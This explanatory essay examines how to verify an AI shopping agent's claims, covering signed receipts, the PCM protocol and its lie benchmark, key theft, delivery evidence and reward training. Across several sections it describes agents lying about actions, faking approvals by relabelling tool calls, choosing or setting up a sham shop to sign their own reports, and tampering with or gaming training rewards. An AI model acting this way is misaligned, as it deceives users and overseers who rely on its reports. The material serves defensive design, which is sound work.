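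According to the draft, a valid record doesn't prove that the information in it was true, that a named person approved the action beforehand, that the receiving system carried it out, or that anything happened in the physical world. Even the status "EXECUTED" means only that the agent's side sent the request or tried to. The agent's operator could therefore present a signed record with that status for the kettle order even if the shop never received the order.

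Toraman also rules that a record can never count as independent evidence of an outcome, because its issuer is the party whose account is in question. He wants separate documents for the outcome, signed by the system that carried out the action or by a witness. In a companion draft, the verifier checks payment claims against a public ledger.

Entering the record in an independent log prevents the operator from quietly replacing it after a dispute has started, because the log's signed confirmation refers to the original. But the log will accept a false record if the signatures and format are correct. Toraman adds that a confirmation proves only that the record was in the version of the log that someone saw. Whoever runs the log could dishonestly show a different version to somebody else, and a user who never queries the log wouldn't find out. He also acknowledges in his draft that nobody had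 yet published a reproducible demonstration of registering these records with an outside log.

One of his rules would be useful for any verifier. The verifier must not treat a lack of acceptable evidence as proof that something didn't happen. If the agent can't prove that it ordered the kettle, the user's software shouldn't treat the order as never placed and let the agent buy another kettle.

### Proof-Carrying Messages

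Ghosh's *PCM* (October 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol for claims that one agent makes to another. The evidence comes from a recorder that the agent making the claim can't control, and another agent can check it offline. In the main example, a customer-service agent asks a payments agent to refund $120 on an order and claims that a manager, Alice, approved refunds of up to $200 on that order.

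A service called the signer holds all the keys. The agent must submit every tool call to the signer, which allows or refuses the call and records it in a log that the agent can't write to. The log is a Merkle tree: the signer hashes each record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash is left, which it signs. To prove that a record is in a log of a million, the agent supplies the record and only about 20 other hashes, and the receiver uses them to recompute the final hash and check it against the signed one.

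A record in the log counts as evidence if a separate executor runs the tool and reports the result directly to the signer, but only as the agent's claim if the agent runs the tool and reports the result itself. The signer fills in the field that marks which of the two a record is, so the agent can't label its own report as evidence.

The receiver then gives each claim one of three results:

- *Proven* means that a record from someone other than the agent establishes exactly what the agent claims.
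- *Unproven* means that the evidence is missing, is only the agent's word, or doesn't settle the matter.
- *Failed* means that the claim is malformed, its evidence is invalid, or the records don't support it.

The middle result is useful because the receiver can treat an honest agent's claim as unconfirmed, rather than as a lie, when the agent lacks evidence.

Connecting a record to a claim turned out to be harder than signing the record. Agents choose the names of their own calls, so in an early draft an agent could name a harmless request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then prove that she had approved "refund-81-approved". The current version requires three linked records: the call that the agent wanted to make, the question that the signer put to Alice, and her answer. Ghosh later found that an agent could still present a real approval for a $5 refund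 with a request for $50, so a further check now compares what Alice approved with what the agent is asking for.

PCM relies completely on the signer. Ghosh suggests running the signer under a different user account, on a different machine or in a different "trust domain" from the agent. These options offer very different protection. Someone who distrusts the agent's operator needs a signer that the operator doesn't run.

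### The PCM-Lies benchmark

To test PCM, Ghosh created 926 messages from real runs. In these runs, software executed tests, fetched web pages and wrote files, and people's accounts approved or rejected requests. Of the messages, 712 contained lies of 16 kinds, such as invented events, altered records, reused messages and expired permissions. Ghosh labelled the messages by what had happened, independently of PCM's conclusions.

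PCM accepted 10 of the 712 lies (1.4%), rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. All 10 relied on genuine but outdated records, like the receipt for a kettle order that the agent has since cancelled. In five cases, the agent cited software tests that had passed but then failed after someone changed the code. In the other five, it cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten.

Ghosh had written down four hypotheses before the first run, and two of them failed:

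- PCM would accept no lies. It accepted 10.
- It would prove at least 99% of honest claims that had proper evidence. It proved 76 of 78, or 97.4%. In the other two cases, the agent had reached a website that answered "page not found", and PCM treated the error as a failure to reach the site.
- It would never treat a claim as proven on the agent's word alone. This held for all 72 such claims.
- Two separately written programs for checking messages would always agree. They agreed on all 926.

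Ghosh deserves credit for reporting the failures, but his final figures come from a benchmark he had already used to improve PCM. In the first full run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. He then fixed some of the weaknesses this exposed, added messages to test the fixes, and ran the benchmark again. That is a good way to improve a protocol, but it makes the 1.4% a less reliable guide to how PCM handles lies he didn't think of.

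For comparison, Ghosh modelled what a receiver could check under six deployed protocols:

| Protocol | What the receiver can check | Lies accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|---|
| PCM | Claims against records that the agent didn't write | 10 |
| AP2 | The user's permission | 504 |
| Verifiable Intent | The user's permission, with a certified user key | 509 |
| SCITT receipts | Whether the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 |
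| RFC 9421 (signed web requests) | The sender's signature, and most repeats | 682 |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended recipient | 702 |
| A2A (messages between agents) | A signed description of the sender | 712 |

The three protocols at the bottom mainly identify the sender, which does little to expose a sender who is lying. Even a receiver that applied the AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 checks together would have accepted 365 lies, or 51.3%. Ghosh concludes that the protocols lack a rule tying each claim to a record from someone other than the sender, and the results support this.

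These results don't show that PCM is 50 times better than AP2 at what AP2 was designed to do. Ghosh designed PCM, chose the kinds of lies and built the benchmark. He also added the six rivals after seeing PCM's results, and he tested models he wrote from their specifications instead of running their software. The software may behave differently.

The comparison is especially uninformative about AP2. Of the 712 lies, 450 concerned software tests, websites and files. AP2 was built to show what a user allowed an agent to buy, so its documents contain nothing about such claims, and the model accepted all 450. It rejected 208 of the other 262, which concerned approvals and permissions, but it rejected 63 of those 208 only because the test messages lacked details that AP2 needs. If it had accepted those 63, it would have accepted 567 lies in total instead of 504. The benchmark also has no lies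 about orders or payments, so it doesn't test the receipts that AP2 provides for purchases.

Checking a PCM message took about a millisecond, and a message with one claim was typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, so processing time and message size are unlikely to be obstacles. Because evidence can become outdated, Ghosh currently recommends that receivers set a maximum age for it. For a later version, he proposes also requiring the agent to supply every record between the event it cites and the moment it sends the message, which would reveal a later failure or change that the recorder captured.

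PCM can't yet prove that an agent bought a kettle. Its four types of claim are that tests passed, a person approved something, the agent reached a website, or the agent wrote a file. If the agent bought the kettle through an executor, PCM could prove that the executor contacted the shop and received a successful response, but not which order the shop accepted. A new type of claim for purchases would need a rule for finding the order number, the item and the total in the response. Shops that sign nothing also tend not to share a format for this information, so someone might have to write and maintain a separate rule for each shop.

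## What a valid signature leaves to trust in the key holder

Whether a shop, a notary or a recorder signs the evidence, the user ends up with someone else's statement. A valid signature on the kettle receipt shows that someone with the shop's private key signed it. To conclude that the shop really has an order for her kettle, the user has to make assumptions about the key holder that the signature can't support.

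### From "the shop signed it" to "it is true"

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, developed a formal way to write such assumptions down, now usually called BAN logic after their initials. "Believes" is a technical term in this logic. A party, which may be a computer, believes a statement if it is entitled to act as though the statement were true. Three rules are enough to analyse a receipt. In these rules, P receives a message X that appears to come from Q:

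```
Message meaning
    P believes that K is Q's public key
    P sees X, signed with the secret key that matches K
    → P believes that Q said X

Nonce verification
    P believes that X is fresh
    P believes that Q said X
    → P believes that Q believes X

Jurisdiction
    P believes that Q controls X
    P believes that Q believes X
    → P believes X
```

"Said" means Q sent X at some point, possibly years ago. "Fresh" means nobody sent X before the current exchange began. "Controls" means Q is an authority on X and others should trust Q about it.

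Suppose the user's software receives a signed message that contains her nonce and the statement "account acct-7731 has an order for one KX-200 at €55". It can reason as follows:

1. The software got the shop's public key from a certificate, and the signature verifies under that key. By the message-meaning rule, it believes that the shop said this.
2. The software drew the nonce a few minutes ago, so the nonce is fresh. Under another rule, a message is fresh if any part of it is fresh. By the nonce-verification rule, the software believes that the shop believes the statement.
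3. The software believes that the shop controls statements about its own orders. By the jurisdiction rule, it believes that the order exists.

Whoever set up the software assumed the first sentence of step 3 before the agent started, and neither the receipt nor anything the software has checked establishes it. Without that assumption, the reasoning stops at "the shop believes that the order exists". Burrows and colleagues define "controls" to mean that whatever the authority believes on the matter is true, so the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Liu makes a similar distinction for the certificates that his agents submit in order to stop. These certificates certify that the recorded evidence supports a claim, "not external truth".

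The other two steps also contain assumptions. By definition, K is the shop's public key only if nobody except the shop, or someone it trusts, ever discovers the matching secret key. The nonce-verification rule works only if parties believe what they say, an assumption the 1989 report states explicitly. Burrows and colleagues said they left out untrustworthy parties and leaked secrets because they wanted to know what honest computers could conclude on a network with intruders. The logic was good at that. For example, it revealed that a draft of the X.509 standard let an intruder replay old messages, because the draft said the recipient didn't need to check a timestamp. Abadi and Tuttle later wrote in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication* that the logic had also caused some confusion, and they gave its formulas a new interpretation.

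For receipts, the important cases are the ones the logic leaves out. Step 1 fails if a thief has the key, step 2 fails if the shop is lying, and step 3 fails if the shop is mistaken.

### What a receipt does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much these failures matter:

odds after the receipt = odds before × P(valid receipt | real order) / P(valid receipt | no real order)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that when the agent says "done", the odds are 9 to 1 that a real order exists, and that shops send a valid receipt for 99% of real orders. The two columns differ only in how often the user gets a valid receipt when there is no real order.

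| For every 1,000 "done" messages | 1% chance of a receipt without an order | 30% chance of a receipt without an order |
|---|---|---|
| Real orders with a receipt | 891 | 891 |
| Receipts without a real order | 1 | 30 |
| Odds that a receipt means a real order | 891 to 1 | 29.7 to 1 |
| Probability of a real order, given a receipt | 99.9% | 96.7% |

Before the receipt arrives, a user who believes the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong. The receipt reduces this to about 0.1% in the first case and 3.3% in the second. The difference is larger if the agent is less reliable. With prior odds of 1 to 1, the probability of a real order would be 99% in the first case and 77% in the second.

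The mathematical strength of the signature hardly affects these results. Suppose a forger without the key had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a valid signature, which is far higher than a sound signature scheme allows. The 1% would rise to 1.0001%, and the odds would fall from 891 to 1 to about 890.9 to 1. Longer keys therefore can't help a user whose problem is a careless or dishonest shop. She needs to reduce the chance that the key holder's signature appears on a false statement.

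### A stolen key

A thief who copies the shop's private key can sign receipts for orders that don't exist, with any nonce and any price, and they will all verify. The same thing happened to Microsoft in 2023 with access tokens, the signed credentials that show an email server that a user has logged in. A US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, describes in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) how a hacking group signed its own tokens with a key Microsoft had created in 2016. The group, which the panel considered affiliated with China, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

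Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but the key stayed active because Microsoft stopped replacing such keys that year after the manual process led to a major outage. Microsoft had no system to warn staff about old keys that were still active. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens allowed it to be used to access the accounts of government departments.

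The obvious defence is *revocation*, publishing a notice that verifiers should no longer accept a key, but it can start only after someone notices the theft. The hackers gained access by 15 May 2023. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed unusual activity on 15 June, before Microsoft did, using a log that was available only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, after the forged tokens had worked for at least 40 days.

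Revoking a key also requires a date. Even under Figuera's rule, which goes by the time in a public log, any forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation date would pass. A shop could backdate the revocation to the theft if it knew when the theft happened. Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how hackers got its key, and by March 2024 it still didn't know how or when they got it. A shop in that position would have to guess, and would leave forged receipts valid if it chose too late a date or invalidate its customers' genuine ones if it chose too early a date.

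Shops can also make keys harder to steal by keeping them in a *hardware security module*, a device that signs on request but is designed never to release the key. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company had moved the keys for its access tokens to such modules and replaced the keys automatically. Microsoft later reported that about 95% of the machines that sign for Entra ID, its login system for organisations, had moved to a service that isolates them further. The module makes a key difficult to copy, but someone who takes over the shop's order server can still get the module to sign a false receipt. This is much better for the shop than losing the key itself, because the attacker can no longer get signatures once the shop regains control of the server.

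The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended measures to limit the damage from a stolen key. Replacing keys automatically, for example every month, limits how long a thief can use one. Using separate keys for separate customers limits how much each key can open. A marketplace could similarly give each of its shops a different key, so that the theft of the kettle shop's key wouldn't compromise the other shops' receipts.

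Comparing receipts with the issuer's own records is probably the most effective safeguard. Google stores a unique identifier for many of its login credentials in a database, so it can reject a credential it never issued, even if the signature is valid. The user's software can make a similar check with the status query that catches cancelled orders, but a thief who also controls the shop's server can send a false answer.

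### An honest shop with false information

Even if the shop's key is safe and its staff are honest, its order book can be wrong. Suppose a fault makes the payment system report a declined card payment as successful. The shop then marks the kettle as paid, and its signing software produces a valid receipt with the status "paid". In BAN logic's terms, the shop believes what it said but does not control the fact.

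Whether a shop can be wrong about what it signs depends on the statement. A shop that signs "we accept this order" has more or less accepted it by signing, even if its warehouse software then loses the order. But it can easily be mistaken about events elsewhere, such as a bank payment or a delivery. The user's software should therefore list which statements it trusts from each signer. It might accept the shop's signed statement about the order but require the payment processor's receipt for the payment. The receipt helps only if the processor didn't copy the same false information from the shop.

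False information can also come from the agent. Burrows and colleagues compare signing a hash to a manager who signs a subordinate's document without reading the details. Recipients act as though the manager knew what it said, which is reasonable only if the manager isn't careless.

A careless shop could make this mistake with the `order_hash` field in the kettle receipt if its software copied the hash from the agent's request instead of computing it from the shop's own record. A dishonest agent could then order the kettle for delivery to a stranger but send the hash of an order document with the user's address, and the shop would sign that hash. The user's software would find that the document matched the hash and the address matched the task, but the kettle would go to the stranger.

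The shop can fix this by computing every hash and filling in every field from its own records, except the nonce, which has to come from outside. The user can't tell from the receipt whether the shop does this. An independent auditor could test the shop's signing software, but the user would then have to trust the auditor, and the shop could change the software after the audit.

### A sham shop

Because a certificate confirms only identity, anyone can register a web domain, get a certificate for it and advertise kettles there. The shop can then take €55, sign a valid receipt and send nothing. The user has good evidence against the shop, but it may be of little use if the shop has disappeared.

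A nonce doesn't help against a dishonest shop either, because the shop can sign this morning's order again with the new nonce. Figuera calls this "service replay". His software treats two receipts as the same event if they have the same signer, authorisation token, action and time, to the nearest second. A dishonest shop could get past this rule by putting a later time on the copy.

The usual defence is a list of approved signers. A consumer group, a payment company or the user's employer could check which shops are genuine and publish their names and keys, and the verifier would reject receipts from any other shop. A list of ten large shops is easy to check but would exclude the small shop with the cheapest kettle, while a list of a million would include that shop and probably many fake ones. A shop can also turn dishonest after it has been approved, for instance if new owners buy it for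 its reputation. Anyone who steals the key that signs the list can add as many shops as they like.

Figuera expects a better identity system to replace his list of services and keys, possibly one that publishes keys through the internet's domain name system. Such a system would make an honest shop harder to impersonate, but a sham shop could publish its own key there just as easily.

### An agent that chooses or controls the signer

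The chance of a false receipt also depends on how the signer is chosen. Suppose one shop in a thousand signs receipts for orders it never recorded. An agent that picks a shop at random will rarely pick that one, but an agent that is looking for the easiest way to finish the task, or that a malicious web page has steered, may pick it every time. A user who judges by the average shop could then underestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand.

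An agent that can open accounts and rent servers could set up the shop itself. The signing key would nominally belong to the shop, but the agent would in effect be signing its own report. The firm that runs the agent could do the same, or pay an existing shop to sign a false receipt, much as a dishonest operator could collude with a notary.

This is another reason to fix the list of permitted signers before the agent starts and to store it where the agent can't change it. If the agent finds a cheaper kettle at a shop that isn't on the list, it can ask the user to approve the shop. Requiring her approval protects her only if she can judge the shop independently, because the reasons for trusting it may come from the agent or from a page the agent has read.

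A list of approved shops doesn't help if one of them is colluding with the agent's operator. Figuera acknowledges that his protocol can't detect this from a single receipt. He suggests looking for other receipts, because a real purchase usually involves several services and each should have a record. He assumes at least one of the services is honest, and describes this check as an additional layer of protection rather than a guarantee.

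### Requiring several signatures

A verifier can apply Figuera's idea by accepting the purchase only if both the shop and the payment processor have signed. In the invented case with a 30% chance of a false receipt, one receipt gave odds of 29.7 to 1. If the processor's receipt is equally reliable and its failures are independent of the shop's, it multiplies those odds by another 3.3, to about 98 to 1.

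If both receipts would mislead in the same cases, the second adds almost nothing. For example, an agent's operator who owns a sham shop can pay it €55 through a genuine processor. The processor will truthfully sign that the money moved, but the odds will stay at about 30 to 1. The number of signatures therefore matters less than whether the signers have different owners, computers and sources of information.

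A shop can also divide its signing key among several machines so that, say, any two out of three must cooperate to sign. This protects well against theft, because someone who breaks into only one machine can't sign anything. But if all three machines read the same order book, they will all approve the same mistake. A dishonest owner also controls all three and can use them to sign a false claim.

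*TessIndex* (2026), a design for identifying agents and checking their work, uses a group of computers as the verifier. They check the receipt for each of the agent's actions, and a program pays the agent only after they agree. Their *Byzantine fault-tolerant* method lets the group reach the right result even if some members, typically up to just under a third, are faulty or dishonest. This protects the user from a verifier that approves a bad receipt. However, if the shop has signed a false statement, the honest verifiers will still agree that the signature is valid.

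### Publishing receipts in a log

A public log can reveal a stolen key sooner. In Figuera's design, the signer encrypts each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log that nobody can alter without detection. The verifier rejects any receipt that isn't in the log, so a thief has to publish forgeries there too. The key's identifier isn't encrypted, so a shop could count the entries under its own key, compare the total with its records, and notice a receipt it didn't issue.

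To do this reliably, the shop needs to see every entry, but a dishonest log operator could leave some out of its answers. Figuera describes three remedies. The log can sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner of the receipts can download the whole log and search it, or signers can publish to several independent logs so that an entry stays hidden only if every log omits it. His first version provides none of these guarantees. The visible identifiers also let competitors count a shop's receipts as easily as the shop can.

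A log does little about the other failures. If the shop is a sham or its order book is wrong, the log will preserve the false receipt. The record can still be useful later, since a shop that signs contradictory receipts can't deny signing them. The log also contains nothing about services that the agent never contacted or that don't issue receipts. Figuera notes that an owner who finds an empty log can't tell whether the agent did nothing or did something elsewhere.

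### Receipts as a training reward

So far we have assumed that the agent's behaviour doesn't change, but it will if a developer uses receipts to train the agent. In *reinforcement learning*, the developer scores the results of the agent's actions, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer might give a shopping agent one point for every task that ends with a valid receipt. This would mainly be useful for training with real shops, because if the developer runs a simulated shop, a program can read its database directly without needing a signature.

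Training rewards the agent for getting receipts, whether or not they correspond to real orders. If the agent finds a shop that signs anything, it will learn to use that shop more often. The rate of false receipts could therefore rise from 1% before training to 30% afterwards, even if the shops don't change.

Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), compares this kind of behaviour to counterfeiting. Money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, and counterfeiters make money without providing either. One of his examples is Eurisko, a program Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s. It rated its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of their proposers, which earned it a very high rating without doing anything useful. Signed records of each rule's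 proposals could have stopped this particular trick, provided the rule had no access to the signing key.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) provides categories that help show which tricks a signature stops. The reward function is the program that turns evidence about the agent's work into a score. An agent can tamper with that program, with the information that goes into it, or with the human feedback that trains it. The paper uses a separate term, *reward gaming*, for exploiting a mistake in the scoring rule without changing anything.

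| Route to an undeserved reward | Example | Does a signature stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the reward function | The agent adds its own key to the list of approved signers | No |
| Tampering with the input, after the shop signs | The agent writes a false receipt or changes the price on a real one | Yes |
| Tampering with the input, before the shop signs | The agent puts a false entry in the shop's order book | No |
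| Tampering with human feedback | The agent persuades the user to rate the wrong kettle as the right one | No |
| Reward gaming | The agent buys the kettle, collects the receipt and cancels the order | No |

Everitt and Hutter use diagrams to explain tampering, with arrows showing what influences what. An agent may have a reason to tamper with anything on a path from its actions to its reward. In the kettle example, one path runs from the agent's request to the shop's order book, then to the signature, the verifier and the reward. Another runs from the agent to a receipt it has written itself. The signature blocks the second path, but the first has to stay open because an honest agent also earns its reward by causing the shop to record an order.

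Human feedback needs particular care because a signature can make it look more reliable than it is. The signature on an approval shows that it came from the user's phone, but not whether the agent gave her accurate information. In a 2013 online discussion, someone who proposed cryptographically signed rewards identified the people who control the key as the weak point.

The developer can protect the reward function by running the verifier on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. This is worth doing with current agents, some of which have already tried to tamper with records they expected a scorer to read. It probably wouldn't be enough for much more capable agents. Everitt and Hutter don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer to change what the agent is trained to pursue, so that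 it would gain nothing by tampering. Yampolskiy thinks a hidden or hardwired reward function would probably work for systems less capable than people but fail with superintelligent ones, which might break the security or influence their designers.

Isolation doesn't prevent reward gaming, but random checks can remove the incentive for it. Suppose the developer gives one point for a receipt, nothing for an honest report of failure, and a penalty for a receipt found to be misleading. If the developer investigates 5% of receipts and always discovers the truth, a misleading receipt earns one point 95% of the time and incurs the penalty 5% of the time, so the penalty must exceed 19 points for honesty to score better on average. But discovering the truth requires evidence that the agent couldn't influence, such as a call to the shop some days later or a look inside the parcel.

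## From a signed order to goods that arrive

When the user's software accepts the shop's receipt for one KX-200 at 12:04 on Tuesday, the kettle is still on a warehouse shelf. The receipt proves that the shop took on an obligation, but whether the kettle arrives by Friday depends on packers, drivers and machines that played no part in the signing. The verifier needs further statements from whoever is near the kettle later.

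### From the warehouse to the kitchen

On Tuesday afternoon, a packer scans the barcode on a kettle box and puts it in a carton. The shop can now sign a dispatch statement with the order number, the carton's tracking number and its weight. Until the user opens the carton, nobody else can know what is in it, and even the shop may know only the barcode. If the factory put a KX-100 in a KX-200 box, the shop will sign a false statement in good faith. The shop also has a reason to sign too early, because prompt dispatch looks good and, if the shop has only reserved the €55, lets it collect the money.

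At 17:20, a driver collects the carton. The carrier can sign that it received a 1.4-kilogram parcel with this tracking number for this address. It doesn't know whether there is a kettle inside and has little reason to check, since the shop pays it to move parcels. On Friday, another driver takes the parcel to the user's street, scans it and leaves it somewhere. The user opens it in her kitchen and is the first person to see the goods since Tuesday.

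| Signer | What it can observe | Reason to sign falsely | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | The barcode and weight of what it packed | To collect the money sooner or look punctual | To leave no evidence of a late or wrong dispatch |
| Carrier | The outside of the parcel, and the time and place of each scan | To meet a delivery target or save a second trip | To avoid liability for a lost parcel |
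| User | The contents | To charge an employer for goods that never came | To keep the kettle and get the money back |
| Device | Whatever reaches its sensor | None of its own, but its owner may have one | None of its own, but its owner can switch it off |

These statements are useful only if the verifier can connect them. Suppose a dishonest shop posts an empty envelope to a stranger in the user's town and gives the user that envelope's tracking number. The carrier will truthfully record a delivery in the right town on the right day. To prevent this, the shop's dispatch statement should contain the hash of the order receipt and the tracking number. The carrier's delivery statement should contain the same tracking number and either the full address or a hash of the address mixed with a random value. The verifier can then trace the order to the parcel and the parcel to an address, and reject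 the delivery if that address isn't the user's.

Current agent payment protocols leave carriers out, so a shop that signs a "delivered" update is usually repeating what the carrier told it.

### When the scan is true and the kettle is missing

The carrier's signed statement "delivered, Friday, 15:10" can be accurate even if the carton is empty, contains a toaster instead of the kettle ordered, or contains a kettle with a cracked lid, because nobody asked the carrier about the contents. The parcel may also have gone to the wrong place. The shop may have printed the wrong address on the label, in which case the driver correctly delivered the parcel to that address. Or the driver may have left it at the wrong flat in the right building, an error that a location reading accurate to ten metres wouldn't reveal.

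Weighing the parcel at each handover would help detect some of these problems. A carton sent without its kettle would be too light, and a parcel that loses a kilogram between the depot and the door has probably lost its contents. Weighing would not reveal that a dishonest packer had substituted a brick of similar weight, or that the kettle was cracked.

The scan can also be false. US postal workers make a "stop-the-clock" scan to record that they have delivered a package or tried to, and they are supposed to make it at the delivery address. *Field Operations Service Review* (2025), by the Postal Service's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (USPS OIG), found that workers made about 1.1 million of these scans inside their own delivery offices in February 2025. That total includes scans such as "available for pickup" and "no access", so it isn't a count of false deliveries, and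 it is well under 1% of the packages the Postal Service handles in a month. Management disagreed with the finding but, according to the auditor's summary of its reply, defended its training and monitoring without challenging the number.

The scan's name suggests a motive, since the scan stops the clock by which customers and managers judge the service. Postal scanners transmit their location, so managers can see that a worker scanned a package at the office. USPS OIG uses scans made away from the delivery point to help choose which offices to inspect, according to its audit of a Los Angeles branch (2025). Of 72 offices it had audited earlier, 58 had fewer improper scans after their audits. A carrier's signed statement should therefore include the scanner's location, so that the verifier can compare it with the delivery point for a single parcel.

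Many carriers add a photograph as proof of delivery. In Citizens Advice's *Parcel problems reach record as 15 million people are let down*, a customer with muscular dystrophy describes a driver who threw a parcel over his back gate onto concrete, photographed it as delivered, and said he had handed it to the resident. The customer had a video, but the driver's photograph was presumably genuine too, so signing it would not have revealed that his account was false.

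A driver for the food delivery company DoorDash accepted an order in Austin, Texas, immediately marked it as delivered and submitted an AI-generated image of the food at the customer's front door. Small (2026) reports in *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* that the customer, Byrne Hobart, posted the image next to a photograph of his real door, which looked completely different. DoorDash banned the driver and refunded Hobart. If the driver had generated the image from a photograph of the actual door, Hobart would have found it much harder to show that the image was fake.

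### The buyer who says nothing came

The verifier can ask the user to confirm delivery. If she signs "one KX-200 received, undamaged", that is better evidence than the shop and carrier can provide together. But if the shop gets to keep the €55 only when she signs, she can keep both the kettle and the money by not signing. If she doesn't sign, the verifier can't tell whether she is cheating or her parcel went missing.

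Hobart's case shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell these apart. ARY News' *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (2026) reports that he admitted his own account would be "pretty easy" to fake. His story became more credible because someone else in Austin, who had no stake in his complaint, described the same experience with a driver who had the same display name.

A one-time code is a partial solution. The user's phone shows a code, she reads it to the driver, and the carrier can't record a delivery without it. This makes it hard for her to deny meeting the driver and hard for him to fake a visit. The code doesn't confirm what was delivered, because she gives it to him before she opens the carton. She should sign for the parcel at the door and for the kettle after she has tested it, since a driver in a hurry won't wait while she boils water. A shop that relies on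 the second signature needs a rule for what happens if she never gives it.

The agent must not be able to provide either the delivery code or the user's signature. An agent that reads her messages could find the code and pass it on, and one that can trigger her signature could confirm a delivery that never happened.

### How often deliveries go wrong

Published figures on delivery problems are plentiful, but they count different things, and their sources have different interests.

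The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 56,478 complaints about non-payment or non-delivery in 2025, with reported losses of $503 million (IC3, 2026). The category combines buyers who paid and got nothing with sellers who shipped goods and weren't paid, so it can't show which side cheats more. The average loss is about $8,900. Few people report small losses to the FBI, so these figures are of little use for judging small purchases.

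Surveys cover the small purchases. In August and September 2025, a polling firm working for Citizens Advice, a British charity, surveyed 8,000 adults who had recently received a parcel from one of five large carriers, and 37% reported a problem with their latest parcel. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, found that 71% of people who received parcels had had at least one problem in the previous six months, up from 68% a year earlier. Citizens Advice is the official consumer advocate for the postal market and wants Ofcom to fine the worst carriers, and Ofcom is considering tighter rules. Both therefore have little reason to understate the problem, though Ofcom also reports that 75% of customers were satisfied overall.

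Both surveys count late parcels and drivers who didn't knock loudly enough, so neither gives a rate of non-delivery. The most relevant number is probably Ofcom's finding that 28% had had a parcel left in an inappropriate place. In those cases, the carrier's "delivered" record may be accurate, but someone may take the parcel before the buyer gets it.

False claims by buyers are harder to count. A shop that refunds a customer often can't tell whether she lied, a thief took the parcel or the driver delivered it next door. Shops can estimate the share of false claims, but they benefit from a high estimate, as do the firms that sell them fraud detection. The verifier needs the share of "delivered" scans for which the right goods didn't reach the buyer, and none of these figures provides it.

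### Lockers, tags and cameras

If the driver and the user both have reasons to lie, it may be better to get the proof from a machine that belongs to neither, such as a parcel locker. The locker could sign a record that the driver closed compartment 12 at 15:10 and that someone opened it with the user's code at 18:02. The locker doesn't move, so the wrong-address problem mostly disappears, and a user who collected the parcel can't easily deny it.

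The locker signs a sensor reading. If its only sensor is a switch on the door, the driver can close an empty compartment and the locker will sign the same statement as if the parcel were inside. A scale or a camera inside would make that harder, but a parcel containing a brick instead of the goods would still pass. The carrier may also own the locker and hold its signing key, in which case the locker's signature adds no independent evidence to the carrier's own claim of delivery.

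A location tag inside the carton has a similar weakness, because it signs only its own position. Someone who opens the carton at the depot can keep the kettle and send the tag on to the user's address. False radio signals can also make a tag report the wrong position.

A well-documented case of a deceived sensor comes from photography. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed records of origin to pictures and other media. The signatures were meant to let anyone check that a picture came from the camera. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way around this check.

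The Z6 III has a multiple-exposure mode, which combines two frames into one picture and lets the photographer use an image already on the memory card as the first frame. Horshack supplied a picture from a camera without the signing feature, then took the second frame with the lens cap on, which added only black. The Z6 III signed the combined picture, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the picture passed an online authenticity check. He later used the same mode to make the camera sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

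The camera signed whatever its software submitted, and the software didn't distinguish between an image captured through the lens and a file from the memory card. Nobody had stolen the camera's key or broken the signature scheme.

Nikon also had trouble withdrawing the signatures. It suspended the service and told customers it would revoke the certificates already on their cameras. But PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that a camera that didn't connect to Nikon's servers could keep signing, and that the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack made the tools check for revocation, his pictures failed. A verifier of delivery evidence needs that check on from the start, because a carrier may have thousands of handheld scanners and will lose some of them.

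Signed photographs would still have made it harder for the DoorDash driver to pass off a generated image as a photograph. He could have printed the image and photographed the print, but that takes more effort than uploading a file. The larger difficulty is that the driver, who has the strongest reason to fake a photograph, carries the camera all day with nobody watching. The user could just as easily stage a photograph of an empty doorstep. A record from a fixed locker run by a third firm is better evidence than a photograph from either person's phone.

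### Banks that pay against documents

Merchants have dealt with this problem for a long time without cryptography. A buyer in New York who orders goods from India doesn't want to pay before they are on their way, and the seller doesn't want to ship them before someone has committed to pay. The usual solution is a *letter of credit*, a bank's promise to pay the seller once the seller presents certain documents. In a typical sale:

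1. The buyer asks her bank to issue the credit and lists the documents that the seller must present.
2. The seller hands the goods to a shipping company and gets a *bill of lading*, the company's signed receipt for the cargo.
3. The seller presents the bill of lading, an invoice and any other listed documents to the bank.
4. The bank compares the documents with the list and pays if they match.
5. The buyer gets the documents from the bank and uses the bill of lading to collect the goods from the ship.

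A bill of lading is evidence, but it also gives its holder title to the goods, so the documents are the bank's security for the money it has advanced (*Tender of Fraudulent Documents*, 1965). The seller can't get paid without giving up control of the cargo, and the bank doesn't release the buyer's money until someone has taken the cargo on board. The kettle shop's receipt doesn't entitle its holder to collect the kettle from the warehouse.

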